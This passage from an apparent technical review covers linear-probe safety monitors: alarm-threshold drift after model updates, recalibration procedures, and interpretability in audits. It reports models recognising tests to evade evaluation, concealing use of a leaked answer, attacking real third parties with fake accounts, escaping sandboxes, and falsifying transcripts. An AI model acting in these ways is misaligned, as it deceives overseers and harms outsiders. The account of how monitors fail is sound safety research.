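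Until someone separates these causes, engineers can't tell in advance whether a probe will keep working after an update. Duan's advice to retest monitors after any fine-tuning, and to run quick checks after quantization, is therefore sensible, even though some probes have proved durable.

### From open models to frontier models

None of these studies tested a closed frontier model. The broadest evidence of failure comes from models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The evidence of durability extends to 32 billion parameters for harmful requests and 70 billion for truth, though the 70-billion-parameter model had only a few kinds of fine-tuning. In the OLMo-3 comparison, the direction moved less in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

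Frontier companies may also train for much longer, or on different tasks, than the reinforcement learning runs that barely moved activations, which used open models. The retraining and realignment results probably generalize better than any particular failure rate, because both methods adapt to wherever the signal has moved. A company can check this on its own models by keeping the old version and a labelled test set.

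It may be impossible to reuse a probe on a new generation of models. Shire and Kim could not test reusing a Gemma 2 probe on Gemma 3 because the two models' activations have different lengths. The old probe has no weights for the extra numbers, so an engineer has to build a new one.

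## Alarm thresholds after an update and how to reset them

An update can move many of a probe's scores across a fixed alarm threshold without changing their order. The probe then keeps its AUC but raises far too many alarms, or almost none.

### How a shift in scores changes the alarm rate

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts have mean 3 and the same spread. An engineer sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The engineer leaves the threshold there while updates shift or stretch all the scores:

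| Effect of the update on all scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Multiplied by 1.2, then up by 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.98 |

With 10 million harmless requests, a rise of 1.3 in the monitor's scores increases false alarms from 100,000 to 1.5 million, which customers or reviewers would notice quickly. A fall of 1.3 is more dangerous because the monitor then misses about three-quarters of attacks, and the drop in alarms looks like an improvement.

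The same shift has a larger relative effect on a stricter threshold. A rise of 0.5 multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by 2.5, a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8. Monitors that block requests without a second check need the lowest false-positive rates, so their rates increase by the largest factor.

### Eighteen tests on public models

Shire and Kim measured how far thresholds move on released models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new one. For each test, they used five versions of the probe and randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to measure the false-positive rate.

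In 10 of the 18 tests the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. These seven tests show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Detection, old → new | AUC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
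| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before and after preference training | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, for Mistral's base model. The table's figure of 17.4 is the average of the ratios from all the splits. The AUC fell by 0.0058 in that test, the largest change in any test. None of the 18 probes needed attention by the AUC criteria of Duan's benchmark, yet the update to Mistral's chat model halved the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught.

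Comparing the two models' activations doesn't reveal the problem either. The activations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested on a common measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, but the false-positive rate tripled.

The tests fall into two groups. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group. In the second group, it doubled in two of nine and fell sharply in one. Most updates in the first group turned a base model into a chat model, while nearly all those in the second revised a model that had already had some post-training. These results are not enough to conclude that thresholds mostly remain valid after later updates.

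The groups also differ in other ways, however. Shire and Kim gave the models plain text in the first group and mostly chat-formatted text in the second. They used an additional dataset in the first group, and they chose the updates by a rule fixed in advance only in the second. When they read the activations at the last position of the chat format in the second group, no rate doubled, and one that had more than doubled instead fell by at least half. Changing the tokens and layer that a probe reads can therefore change whether a rate rises or falls after an update, so an engineer has to measure the monitor in use.

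*The base case*, an anonymous paper posted on the review site OpenReview in October 2026, gives some independent support for the idea that later updates do less damage. According to Shire and Kim, it moved probes between training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Apertus 8B with a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. The rankings held but the threshold drifted, and it drifted less when the starting model had already been post-trained. The paper recommends revalidating a probe at its operating point after every update.

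### Checking the mean and spread of the scores

To explain these changes, Shire and Kim tried a model that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. It converts each old score x into a calculated new score:

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The false-positive rate is the share of calculated scores at or above the threshold.

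In the second group of updates, the model matched the actual change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of these rates had hardly moved, so they were easy to match. Of the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model matched 17, and a version that used only the mean matched 9. Updates therefore often stretch or compress the scores as well as shifting them. The calculation needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates, so it can only explain a change after the update.

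A company can use the same idea as a check. It runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model, takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and assumes a normal distribution:

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

T is the threshold and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the rise of 1.3 in the first table, the estimate is 0.15/0.01, or 15. The check gives a warning if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

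Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate test prompts had at least doubled or at least halved, which was true of about 103:

| Check | Damaged cases it flags | Undamaged cases it clears |
|---|---|---|
| AUC fell by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
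| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts that reach the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC check is meant to detect a loss of ranking, and there was little loss to detect, so its low score doesn't make it a bad check. But it can't replace a measurement at the threshold. The test for any change warns too often, flagging almost half of the harmless updates.

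The direct count does about as well as the estimate and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it is the natural choice for a company with plenty of stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten reach the threshold, and that number could easily be six or fourteen by chance. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, which helps with small samples, but it is inaccurate if high scores are more common than a normal distribution implies. The 156 combinations come from only nine pairings of an update with a dataset, and performance varied between them. For Qwen2.5, the estimate missed about two-thirds of the few damaged layers.

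### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, an engineer runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, sorts the new scores, and picks the score that only the target share of prompts reach. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, this is about the tenth-highest score. The probe's weights stay the same, and the engineer needs no new labels.

In the nine tests of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Those averages cover 1,000 random splits, but a company resets its threshold only once. If it uses a single sample of 1,000 prompts, the true rate after the reset has a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.7%.

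Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples an engineer needs:

n ≈ 4/(r²·p)

where p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. At a target of 1%, an error of up to 50% either way requires 1,600 examples, 25% requires 6,400 and 10% requires 40,000. At 0.1%, each figure is ten times as large.

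If a company must not exceed its target false-positive rate, it can use Gao's stricter method, which chooses a threshold that keeps the true rate below that target with 95% confidence. With 1,000 independent harmless prompts and a 1% target, the monitor may raise an alarm only for scores above the fifth-highest score among those prompts. The false-positive rate would then average about 0.5%, but the stricter threshold would also reduce detection somewhat.

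Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. The probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts on Mistral's base model. After the update to a chat model, it caught 79.1% at the old threshold because it flagged far more prompts of all kinds, and 35.1% once the threshold was reset. On a second dataset, detection was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% after the reset. In the other seven tests in this group, detection after the reset was close to or above its level before the update.

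The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic that the monitor checks. *The base case* found that a reset restored the rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold. A threshold based on general chat may therefore be wrong for a coding assistant. Anyone who can edit the stored prompts can change what the monitor catches, so a company has to control who can edit them.

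An engineer can reset the threshold using recent live traffic instead of stored prompts, choosing it so that the monitor flags the same share of all requests as before. Shire and Kim found that this works while the share of harmful requests stays constant. When they raised that share from 1% before the update to 5% after it, the false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%. Because the share of flagged requests was fixed, the extra attacks pushed the threshold higher, so a monitor reset this way would be weakest when attacks were most frequent.

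Many companies use several thresholds on one score, such as one to log a request and a higher one to block it. Berlin's method converts the raw scores to a scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Engineers refit the conversion for each release and can leave the rules that use the converted scores unchanged. Berlin tested the method on a detector of credit-card fraud, fitting the conversion on about 60,000 legitimate transactions. On 139,000 other legitimate transactions, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets for target rates of 0.1% or higher. The test covered only one detector and did not include a change from one release to the next.

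### When a new threshold is not enough

A new threshold can correct a shift in the scores, but it can't restore information that the probe no longer detects. Varshney (2026) created both problems in artificial data in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. A shift reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% and left AUC unchanged. For a large shift, choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney weakened the signal relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%, and AUC fell by up to 0.13.

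To tell a shift in scores from a weaker signal, Varshney recommends plotting each prompt's new score against its old one and fitting a line. If the update only shifted the scores, the slope is close to 1 and the line lies above or below the diagonal where old and new scores are equal. A flatter slope with more scatter suggests a weaker signal.

A company with labelled prompts can test more directly whether resetting the threshold is enough. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studied probes on models made less safe by a small amount of fine-tuning. It compared three thresholds: the old one, one reset on harmless prompts alone, and the best one found using labels. If even the best threshold leaves accuracy well below its old level, the engineer has to change the probe or its input.

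Realignment, which changes the input, repaired the AUC in Duan's benchmark, but it can leave the false-positive rate wrong. The engineer fits the map to reduce the average error over all the activations, whereas a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few prompts with the highest scores. If the map is fitted by regression, its predictions also tend to be less spread out than the true values. Suppose it shrinks every score to 0.8 times its old value. The AUC doesn't change, but with the threshold still at 2.33, the false-positive rate in the first example falls from 1% to 0.2%, and detection falls from 75% to 53%.

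Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map on their two groups of updates and on nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. With a regression map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map that can only rotate or reflect the activations, it missed by that much in 13. This is consistent with regression compressing the scores, but their more detailed tests of that explanation gave mixed results. In these cases the probes had kept their ranking without any repair, so there was little for realignment to improve. If an update has worsened the ranking, an engineer can realign the activations first and then reset the threshold on the realigned scores.

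Retraining is the most thorough repair, but it requires labelled examples of both classes and a new threshold, because the scores change. Shire and Kim found that retraining typically changed AUC by less than 0.01 on their updates, so retraining after each one would have been a lot of work for a problem that a new threshold mostly solved. Duan's results are a better reason to keep the labelled examples, because fine-tuning often damaged the ranking itself.

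### A revalidation procedure

These results support a routine that runs after every change to the model's weights, however small. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for only 25 steps on a dataset about safety, and at the worst layer the false-positive rate rose to 21 times its target. The same number of steps on general instructions raised it to at most 1.6 times the target. Longer training didn't do more damage. They ran each kind of training only once, but the safety run shows that a short fine-tune can ruin a threshold.

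A company should also run the check after it quantizes the model or changes the chat format or the default system prompt, since each can change the activations. Checking after a hardware change is a lower priority. When Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two types of chip, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. Regular checks between updates are also useful, because the traffic can change while the model stays the same.

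The company needs to keep:

- the harmless prompts themselves, because old scores are no use for testing a new model;
- a second set of harmless prompts for measuring the rate after a reset, because the set that determined the threshold will match the target automatically;
- labelled harmful prompts in each category that matters, none of them from the probe's training data;
- the old model or its saved activations, in case the probe needs realignment;
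- the probe's weights, layer, token positions, chat format and threshold.

Before the new model takes any traffic, an engineer runs the stored prompts through it and measures the false-positive rate and detection rate at the old threshold. The engineer then finds the threshold that gives the target false-positive rate on the new model and measures the detection rate for each category at that threshold. Without this second measurement, a rise in all the scores looks like an improvement in detection. Recording AUC is also useful, because a fall in AUC suggests that resetting the threshold won't be enough.

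| Result on the updated model | Action |
|---|---|
| Both rates are close to their old values | Keep the threshold and record the result |
| The false-positive rate is off target, but detection at the target rate is as good as before | Reset the threshold and confirm it on the second set |
| Detection at the target rate has fallen | Realign or retrain, then set a new threshold |
| A retrained probe still misses too many attacks | Withdraw the monitor |
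| There are too few harmless prompts to set a threshold | Leave the monitor off and collect more |
| The stored prompts no longer resemble the traffic | Collect new ones before setting any threshold |

The last two rows follow Gao, who points out that more data of the same kind can establish a threshold but can't correct for a change in traffic or make a weak probe useful. While a monitor is off, the company needs a substitute, such as a language model that reads the text. If the company has no substitute, it can delay the update.

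Suppose a company has 10,000 stored harmless prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%. After an update, 420 of the prompts reach the old threshold, a rate of 4.2%, but the AUC has barely changed. At a new threshold that only 100 of the prompts reach, which meets the 1% target, the monitor catches 73% of the labelled attacks, compared with 75% before the update, so the engineer resets the threshold. If the monitor had caught only 50%, the engineer would have had to realign or retrain it.

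The size of change that counts as a failure should depend on what an alarm does. Shire and Kim's factor of two is a convention for research, and a company may want to act on a smaller change if its monitor refuses requests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests with a 1% target and in five with a 5% target, so a company should run the check at the target rate it uses.

### Model-risk guidance for US banks

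Banks face a similar problem with the statistical models they use for tasks such as credit scoring. The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, was the main US guidance on the subject until *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

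Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. How often the bank repeats the validation depends on factors including the "frequency and scope of model changes". If the model's performance differs meaningfully from what the bank expected, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. For a probe, recalibration corresponds roughly to resetting the threshold, and redevelopment to retraining the probe.

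The guidance leaves the timing to each bank and sets no numerical limits. The procedure for monitors is stricter in one respect, because it requires a test after every update. This is reasonable when the test takes one pass through stored prompts and a small fine-tune can multiply the false-positive rate.

The guidance also calls for critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the authority to get changes made. For a monitor, this would mean that the engineer who built the probe isn't the only person deciding whether it passes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. A company that has to release an urgent update could do the same, for example by sending more requests to a second check until the tests are complete. The guidance also expects banks to validate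 products from outside suppliers, even when the supplier doesn't disclose the code or data. Validation is easier for a company that runs a probe on another developer's open model, because it can test each new version itself.

The guidance is not binding, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. A linear probe is neither, so it could arguably count as a model under the guidance even though the language model it reads does not. The guidance doesn't address probes that read excluded models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the regulators planned to ask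 for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

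## Use in release audits and incident investigations

A team that studies one model before release, or one event after an incident, can relax several of the criteria for a live monitor. The model's weights stay fixed during the work, so the team doesn't need to revalidate its tools after updates. Specialists can read the output themselves, and a false lead only takes up their time. Suppose a tool produces 20 leads and two prove true. A monitor that refused requests with the same accuracy would turn away nine harmless users for every attacker. A team that needs half a day to check each lead would spend ten days to make two discoveries, which may be well worth it before a major release.

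Corroboration matters more than speed in audits and investigations, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and there may be only one event to study. Suppose one lead in ten is true, and each method supports a true lead three times as often as a false one. One supporting result raises the probability that a lead is true from 10% to 25%, a second to 50% and a third to 75%. This holds only if the methods make their errors independently. Two tools that read the same activations may share an error, so replaying the event with one detail changed can add more evidence than a second reading.

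### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports results on 100 "honeypots", scenarios in which the model can do something unethical and apparently escape notice. In one, the model plays a company assistant that has leaked its employer's techniques and can delete the incriminating files while logging is off. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in about 11% of the honeypots and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test, which makes its result suspect.

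Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model from outside, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic could investigate further because it had the weights.

Its researchers first looked for SAE features that had become more active on such tests during post-training. They found four, including "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". They also exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one, by choosing each token from the scores

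s = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

where s_new and s_old are the scores the two models give to each possible next token. With α = 1, the exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one honeypot it recognised a test that Sonnet 4.5 itself had not mentioned. This method doesn't rely on feature labels, so it is useful corroboration.

To test whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers reran the honeypots while subtracting one of 14 directions from the model's activations at every token. Ten of the directions were SAE features. The other four were differences between activations on contrasting texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

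All 14 directions reduced mentions of a test. Some also produced unethical actions, at rates of 8–9% for the most effective direction and 0–5% for most others. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of a test less and produced no unethical actions, so a strong disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The control is weaker for the four directions made from contrasting texts, because those directions varied in length and the random features did not match their lengths.

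The 8% figure is also uncertain. Eight unethical actions in 100 prompts give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%, and picking the highest of 14 results exaggerates the effect. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, at least one would reach 8% about half the time. The researchers also set the steering strength by hand, looking for the largest effect that left the text coherent.

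The effect varied between evaluations:

| Evaluation | Mentions of a test, no steering | Unethical actions, no steering | Unethical actions, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The most effective steering reversed most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but nearly all of the improvement on research sabotage remained. Steering a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training increased its unethical actions more, sometimes beyond Sonnet 4's rate. This suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

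### What the steering vector removed

Subtracting a direction could stop the model from recognising tests, or only from mentioning them. It could also weaken the model's ethical behaviour directly or damage its reasoning. Each possibility requires a different check.

With steering, the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual even when it misbehaves. Anthropic says one possible explanation is that steering impaired the model's reasoning. The researchers discarded garbled transcripts, but that catches only severe impairment. They could measure milder impairment by running ordinary reasoning tests with steering on.

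In a separate set of simulated conversations, the steered model wrote that using a certain dataset would violate company policy, and then trained on it anyway. A misunderstanding of the rule therefore does not explain the violation. Steering may have made the model less likely to recognise that it was being tested, but it may also have directly weakened its ethical behaviour.

To separate these two explanations, researchers need scenarios that the model doesn't take for tests. In those scenarios, steering should change little if it only removes test recognition, but it should still cause harm if it weakens ethical behaviour. The financial-crimes evaluation comes closest because the model mentioned a test in only 10% of cases, and steering never produced an unethical action. That favours the recognition explanation, though the model may have recognised more tests than it mentioned. Anthropic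 also notes that the contrasting texts don't refer to good or bad conduct, but it can't rule out that the directions mix test recognition with ethical behaviour.

A stronger check would use a model whose real behaviour is already known. Researchers can train a model to misbehave only when it takes a situation to be real, then see whether subtracting the direction brings out that behaviour in a test. Tim Hua describes a project that trains models to act differently during evaluations. Researchers can also check without steering, by rewriting the honeypots until the model no longer recognises them as tests and seeing whether unethical actions appear at a similar rate.

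Anthropic also checked whether the four features mattered without steering. It took ten replies to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model and used the features to predict which were unethical. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance, so the features explain a small part of the model's behaviour.

The evidence supports the conclusion that test recognition contributed to the 0% score, but not that the model's true rate was 8%. That was enough reason to distrust the 0% and build more realistic tests. A method that relies on hand-set strengths and gives 14 different answers would be useless as a live monitor, but auditors can learn from the range of answers.

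The underlying problem has continued in later models. Anthropic reported that the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the system card, describes an episode in which internal evidence helped to interpret the behaviour of an earlier version of the model. A database query had accidentally shown the model answers it was not supposed to see. The model submitted the leaked value but widened its confidence interval to make it "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation and rationalising theft were active, and text generated from the activations described cheating while keeping "plausible deniability".

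The transcript alone established that the model had used a forbidden answer. The internal evidence helps in judging why the model widened the interval, since a wide interval can also express real uncertainty. This evidence supports the view that the model was concealing its use of the answer, but not conclusively, because such features might also respond to a discussion of how plausible an answer looks. The final version did not show this behaviour.

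Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) relied mainly on behavioural audits, trial use inside the company, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models, and tests of whether the model could act covertly. Interpretability played only a small part in the overall assessment, and the update describes this work on recent models as limited and as a source of additional reassurance. Anthropic judged the risk very low but higher than for its previous models.

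### The September 2026 incident assessment

The September 2026 assessment applied several methods to the same events. In the case of the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had really taken its environment for a simulation:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | The model described about 1% of the evidence it met as real and 72% as simulated |
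| Showing each piece of evidence separately to new copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of it real |
| Replaying the decision to publish, with added signs of the real internet | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted against it about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays |
| Template lens | Words such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions where the model called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in matched text |
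| NLA | At 44 of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated (19%), the NLA's text indicated that it was real |

The second and third rows already show that the model could recognise the evidence but that doing so rarely changed its actions. The internal evidence adds a hint that the model may have had doubts it did not write down. The template lens result has a control, but Anthropic gives no comparable baseline for the NLA's 19%. Running the NLA on an exercise that really was simulated would show how often it produces such texts by mistake.

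Investigators also asked the model about its actions and ran the NLA on its replies. In 103 of 2,430 replies (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless, the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the NLA may have just been describing the text.

In the second incident, an internal research model tested whether its internet access was real, wrongly concluded that it was using a replica, and broke into an outside company's system. The NLA showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at only one point in the transcript. The rest of the internal evidence did not indicate that the model had hidden doubts, which slightly favours an honest but biased mistake.

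Anthropic then asked this model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 replies it answered no, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. In ten of the 210, the NLA repeatedly described rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of rationalisation in replies where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That is the right comparison, but it may have included too few replies. If it covered only the other 15 of the 225, a rate of 5%, about the same as ten in 210, would produce no cases about half the time.

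In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, wrongly assuming it had permission. Replays were enough to show this, and Anthropic reports no evidence from the model's internals for this incident. The model wrote openly that the company was real, and adding more evidence of that had no effect on its behavior. Adding a notice that access was prohibited cut its actions against the company from about 69% of replays to 23%.

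The Mythos 5 case also shows why investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on a model's own explanation. A language model that Anthropic uses to review transcripts flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Investigators can therefore get independent evidence from a model's actions as well as its activations.

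### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The test deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

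Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated that case for AISI. They paused the transcript just before the attack, took the model's summary of its work so far, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer. When asked, the model usually answered after about four additions that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when left to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

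Anthropic's replays gave similar results. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These findings come from behaviour and written reasoning, not from activations. They show that the model's answers differed from its actions, but don't explain why.

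Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models attacked less, and internal evidence could help explain why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote more often about the possibility of an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

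Researchers could investigate this by adapting the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. They could subtract directions for test recognition from a newer model and see whether the attacks return, with the same controls for damage and for ethical behaviour. A large rise in attacks would support AISI's concern. No rise would favour better training as the explanation, provided that another measure confirmed that the model no longer recognised the test. AISI would need Anthropic's cooperation because the experiment requires the model's weights.

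### The Hugging Face incident

In another July 2026 incident, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but could not run the main model.

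*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that a search for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" found none of them in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page account. A word search can't prove that nobody examined the model's internals. But METR wrote that it could not query the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Without a working copy, an analysis of the model's internals after the event was very unlikely.

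Even with a copy of the model, investigators would have had a problem with the transcripts, because METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Running a falsified passage through the model produces activations for the altered text, not the activations from the original run. Probe scores recorded while the agents were running would have avoided this problem, as long as the agents couldn't edit them too.

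### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

OpenAI engaged Goodfire in November 2026, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire has a different kind of access from the Hugging Face investigators. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse model internals with Goodfire's own software, focusing on monitoring training runs, finding faults in them, and alignment.

OpenAI says assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. With checkpoints from different stages of training, Goodfire could look for the kind of change that Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5 and find out when it began. Goodfire could also repeat an internal team's steering experiment with its own controls, which an outsider with access only to transcripts can't do.

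Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the extra help, but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also notes that the access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

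Contract work can still make a model safer, because an outside team may find a training fault that insiders missed. Its value to the public as an audit depends on whether Goodfire publishes enough detail, including its controls and negative results, for others to judge the findings.

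## Why research progress can outrun practical value

Many interpretability methods have not proved useful even to auditors, who can use tools that no engineer would put in a live product. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented case. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that the field received tens of millions of dollars after early successes in 2023. By 2025, SAE features had generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. Meanwhile, researchers kept producing SAEs that scored better on the field's own measures.

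### Scores that don't measure usefulness

Researchers counted a new SAE design as progress if it reconstructed activations more closely with the same number of active features, or equally closely with fewer.

One common score for reconstruction replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model then predicts text:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

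Here L is the model's normal prediction loss, L₁ is its loss with the SAE's reconstructions, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12. The SAE then recovers 9.8/10, or 98%. But replacing activations with zeros damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Another approach is to estimate how much less training compute would have produced the same loss. If loss falls with training compute C as 1.7 + k·C^(−0.15), the SAE in this example raises the part above 1.7 from 0.3 to 0.5, which matches the loss of a model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting the best SAEs of the time at one layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of its compute. In the replies,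 the interpretability researcher Leo Gao agreed that compute was the better scale. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, answered that the conversion is difficult and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an SAE.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes the work Nanda's team did on SAEs for much of 2024 as a tactical mistake. The team had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but could not say what a lower error allowed anyone to do. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. In the comparison of eight SAE designs on 113 classification tasks, newer designs brought no statistically significant gain, which supports the team's view.

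Research scores can be a good guide for a while. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced more informative texts as reconstruction improved, but in the later Qwen3-8B runs, informativeness and reconstruction eventually diverged.

### Chosen examples

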